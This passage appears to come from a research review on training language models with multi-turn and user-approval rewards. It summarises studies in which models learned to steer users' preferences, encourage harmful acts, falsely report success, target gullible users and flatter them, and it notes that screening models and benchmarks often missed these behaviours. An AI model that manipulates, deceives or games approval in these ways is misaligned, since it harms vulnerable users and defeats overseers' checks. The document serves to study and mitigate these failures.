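These results do not show whether multi-turn RLHF works, because the tests measure finished assistants and developers seldom disclose how they train on conversations. *UXBench Pro* gives a partial view of work at one company, Tencent. Hong and colleagues describe reward models trained on users' likes and dislikes, choices between two answers, and requests for a new reply. All this feedback concerns single replies. The paper uses these models to evaluate assistants, so it does not show how Tencent trains its own.

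*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* attributes the lack of questions to training that mostly rewards direct answers to single messages. The effect of the prompt fits this explanation, since it shows that the model could ask questions but usually didn't. *ProactBench* (2026) similarly describes assistants' tendency to show little initiative after finishing a task as a default behaviour rather than a limit on what they can do. But training on demonstrations in which the assistant always answers immediately could produce the same habit, even if the developer later used feedback on whole conversations.

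A good score would be just as hard to interpret, because a change to the prompt can raise it. In PrefEval, adding one sentence to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7 to 91 per cent without any change to its training. A memory feature can work similarly by storing notes on what a user has said and adding them to later prompts. A model trained on a shared reward can follow these notes as it would any other instruction. The benefit depends on whether the notes contain the right information. In *HorizonBench*, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9 per cent on changed preferences with a memory system called Mem0 and 19.3 per cent with the full history.

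To isolate the effect of multi-turn RLHF, researchers would need to run the comparison with single-turn training described earlier, without memory or special instructions. The Qwen3.5-27B experiment comes closest because it compares the same model before and after training. But its reward was based on how much missing information the model recovered, rather than on people's judgments of which of two conversations they preferred.

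## Can training on a user's approval teach a model to steer that user?

A policy that earns reward over several turns can raise its score by giving users what they want, or by changing what they say or want so that they become easier to please. CURIO's "controlling behavior" took the second route, but it targeted the user model. If the reward were the user's own approval, the same behavior would target the person.

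Suppose a student who prefers stories has two lessons and rates each from 0 to 1. The teacher is only moderately good at storytelling, so a story lesson gets 0.6. An activity lesson gets 0.3. But if the teacher remarks during the first activity that stories are for slow learners, the student comes to prefer activities and rates the next one 0.95.

A policy that plans one lesson ahead tells a story, because the story scores 0.6 and the remark only 0.3. If it plans two lessons ahead, it makes the remark, because the total is 0.3 + 0.95 = 1.25, compared with 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20 for stories. A critic credits the remark with the student's later enthusiasm, just as it would credit a good clarifying question. A third-party judge offers little protection, because the transcript shows a student who has come to like the lessons.

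### Whose standards count when preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. It replaces the fixed user type u in Wan and colleagues' decision process with θ, which covers a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each of the system's actions can change θ. The reward for turn h is then R_θ(turn h), and the developer has to choose which θ to use.

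| Whose standards apply | Total reward | Two stories | Activities with the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's at each lesson | Σ_h R_θ_h(turn h) | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| The student's after the last lesson | Σ_h R_θ_H(turn h) | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| The student's before the first lesson | Σ_h R_θ_0(turn h) | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The middle row shows what happens when the student gives a single judgement at the end. Steering scores highest there because the changed student approves of both activity lessons. Conversation-level feedback can therefore reward this remark as well as a good question.

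Using the original preferences removes the incentive in this case but causes problems in others. If a user of a therapy chatbot initially endorses unhealthy thoughts, a policy that serves his initial preferences will encourage those thoughts and may resist his later change of mind. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A policy that serves his initial wish pushes him into that life and keeps him in it.

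Shortening the horizon helps only with some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. They prove that if influence leads to higher average ratings in the long run, a long enough horizon always makes it the best policy. But clickbait brings immediate reward and erodes trust later, so a longer horizon discourages it.

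Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find fault with all of them. Their own proposal allows a system to influence a person only if the person would prefer the result to having no system, judged by every set of preferences they might come to have. In several of their examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. Banning all influence would also rule out useful systems, since people go to teachers and therapists partly to change. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

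### Simulated users who reward the wrong thing

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from a user's approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds of conversation with another language model, which played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They used the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones.

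| Situation | What the simulated user approved of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to drink, gamble or steal | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | The conversation, after having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
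| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the situations. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

Most people would not give a high rating to a therapist who praised their gambling, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they rated harmful encouragement highly. These users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else.

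The model also learned to target gameable users when the profile did not mention gullibility and the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. When the clues were faint, it struggled to tell users apart in one turn but managed it in two. In a further version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could identify gameable users only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with others. Personalisation requires a model to infer hidden traits from a user's answers and adapt to them, and here the reward led the model to use that skill harmfully.

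The remedies helped only in part. Adding standard safety data to the training did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three quarters of the data. In separate runs, GPT-4o-mini screened out harmful conversations before training. This reduced harmful behaviour in some situations, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about success and instead nudged users away from booking. GPT-4o-mini often missed this nudging.

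Public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity also often failed to reveal the problem, because scores barely changed. On these benchmarks, the model trained with 2 per cent gameable users looked the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make models much safer in the therapy chats.

This early result comes from deliberately unfavourable conditions, in which the booking tool always failed and harmful choices always led to a good experience. No real users took part, though Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged them. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Longer runs of up to ten turns were unstable and did not produce significantly more harm, so the experiments do not confirm that longer horizons make manipulation worse.

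The models also did not learn to change what users want. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper changes to a person's preferences or values. Most other personalisation experiments could not have detected such changes either. In CURIO, for example, a policy can mislead an observer about a student's taste but cannot change it.

### Approval from real users

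In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change.

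OpenAI's usual pre-release checks did not stop the update. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, although measuring approval is a poor way to check a model that has learned to seek it.

OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help reduce flattery that users come to regret. But Carroll and colleagues' argument implies that it could also reward influence that makes users easier to satisfy.

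At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to with a heart. They added its score, as an approval reward, to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on the approval reward raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7 per cent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 per cent. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

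When training gave too much weight to hearts, the model began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart when they close a conversation on a warm note, so the model had learned to imitate these warm goodbyes. This is reward hacking with real feedback, but it is much milder than the behaviour in the simulations. The study did not test whether the model singled out vulnerable users.

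*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for replies that could distort a user's view of reality. It puts severe cases, such as confirming a delusion, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Among moderate and severe cases, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, which users mostly sought themselves. In these cases, the potential for distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. The study cannot show whether training on approval caused any of this, but its figures suggest that training on users' approval would reward some harmful replies.

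*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes closer to testing influence on people directly. Its experiments with participants in the United States, Britain and India measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour change. They do not compare models trained on users' approval with models trained without it.

### Memory can increase agreement

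OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with 38 people who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models personal dilemmas and measured how often the advice did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Adding a memory profile of the participant increased this kind of agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Some models also became more agreeable after invented conversations unrelated to the participant, so part of the effect may come from the length of the context alone.

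Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared full conversation histories with commercial memory systems, which extract short notes and add them to later prompts. In each simulated history, the user expressed a mistaken belief. The table covers questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without any history, and shows how often it then switched to the answer that fitted the user's belief.

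| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes tend to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction, and Bensal and colleagues consider this the main cause of the increase. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the mistaken moral view (43.7 per cent) or criticised it (42.1 per cent). It fell to 6.9 per cent if the user had conceded the point. Memory could also help when the user's stated belief was correct, because the notes often led a model to correct an answer it had first got wrong.

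These experiments show that information about a user can increase a model's agreement with that user even without further training. They did not train models on approval, but such training could easily build on this tendency.

### Rewarding facts and outcomes

One possible remedy is to base the reward on a fact about the user that the model cannot change by talking. CURIO's accuracy bonuses work this way. They improved personalisation, whereas the entropy bonus led to controlling behaviour, but these results come only from simulation, where developers know the user's true type. With real people, someone has to record the fact beforehand, and it may later become outdated.

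Another approach is to ask for the user's judgement after they have seen the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping advisers for simulated customers who could not see the products' specifications. A customer's true benefit was −1 for buying a product that failed their requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid 800 dollars when a suitable product was available for 600 scored 0.75.

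Liang and colleagues trained language models to advise customers on purchases. When customers rated the adviser at the end of the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their true benefit fell below zero. One adviser claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In an alternative method, a language model simulated the result of the purchase, and customers rated the adviser only after learning whether the product met their needs. Satisfaction and true benefit then rose together. Liang and colleagues also report that both measures improved in a study with human participants.

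The method works because the simulated outcome does not depend on the adviser's sales talk. It therefore corrects false expectations but does not deal with changed preferences. A customer who wanted a cheap television and was talked into wanting an expensive one may still be happy with it later. In the teaching example, the student would keep approving of the activity lessons, which is why Carroll and colleagues count retrospective judgement among the objectives that reward influence.

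### Limits on what a model may ask, infer or store

Rewarding a model for asking about users also reduces their privacy. In the earlier teaching example, asking and then adapting scored 0.90, while always offering activities scored 0.70. If the question is about something the student would rather keep private, such as a learning disability, and answering it does 0.25 of harm, asking scores only 0.65 and leaves the student worse off. Even if the developer subtracted that harm from the reward, a bonus of 0.105 for identifying the user would raise the reward for asking to 0.755, so the policy would still favour asking. The rewards in CURIO, RLPA and STaR-GATE don't subtract the harm. STaR-GATE at least ties the reward to the answer the user needs, whereas RLPA's profile reward encourages guessing even about sensitive traits.

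A model may be able to infer a user's political views without asking. Jain and colleagues had two models try this using two weeks of each participant's ordinary queries. Participants judged the inferences at least somewhat accurate in 71 per cent of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. When the inference was accurate, the model's explanations of political topics moved closer to the participant's views.

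*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of memory that make sycophancy more likely: strong beliefs, preferences tied to identity, and claims to expertise. Developers could stop systems from storing these, but the benchmark does not test whether that helps. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that more sophisticated memory systems tend to personalise too much, so better storage alone is not a remedy. The best evidence is for changing what the stored notes contain. Bensal and colleagues found that including the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarising the whole history, substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

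Limits on stored information about a user cannot stop a policy from learning about that user within the conversation. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, removing the stored profile did not prevent targeting, and a ban on recording gullibility would not have covered a favourite colour. As long as the reward favours exploiting certain users, the policy can use other signs to identify them.
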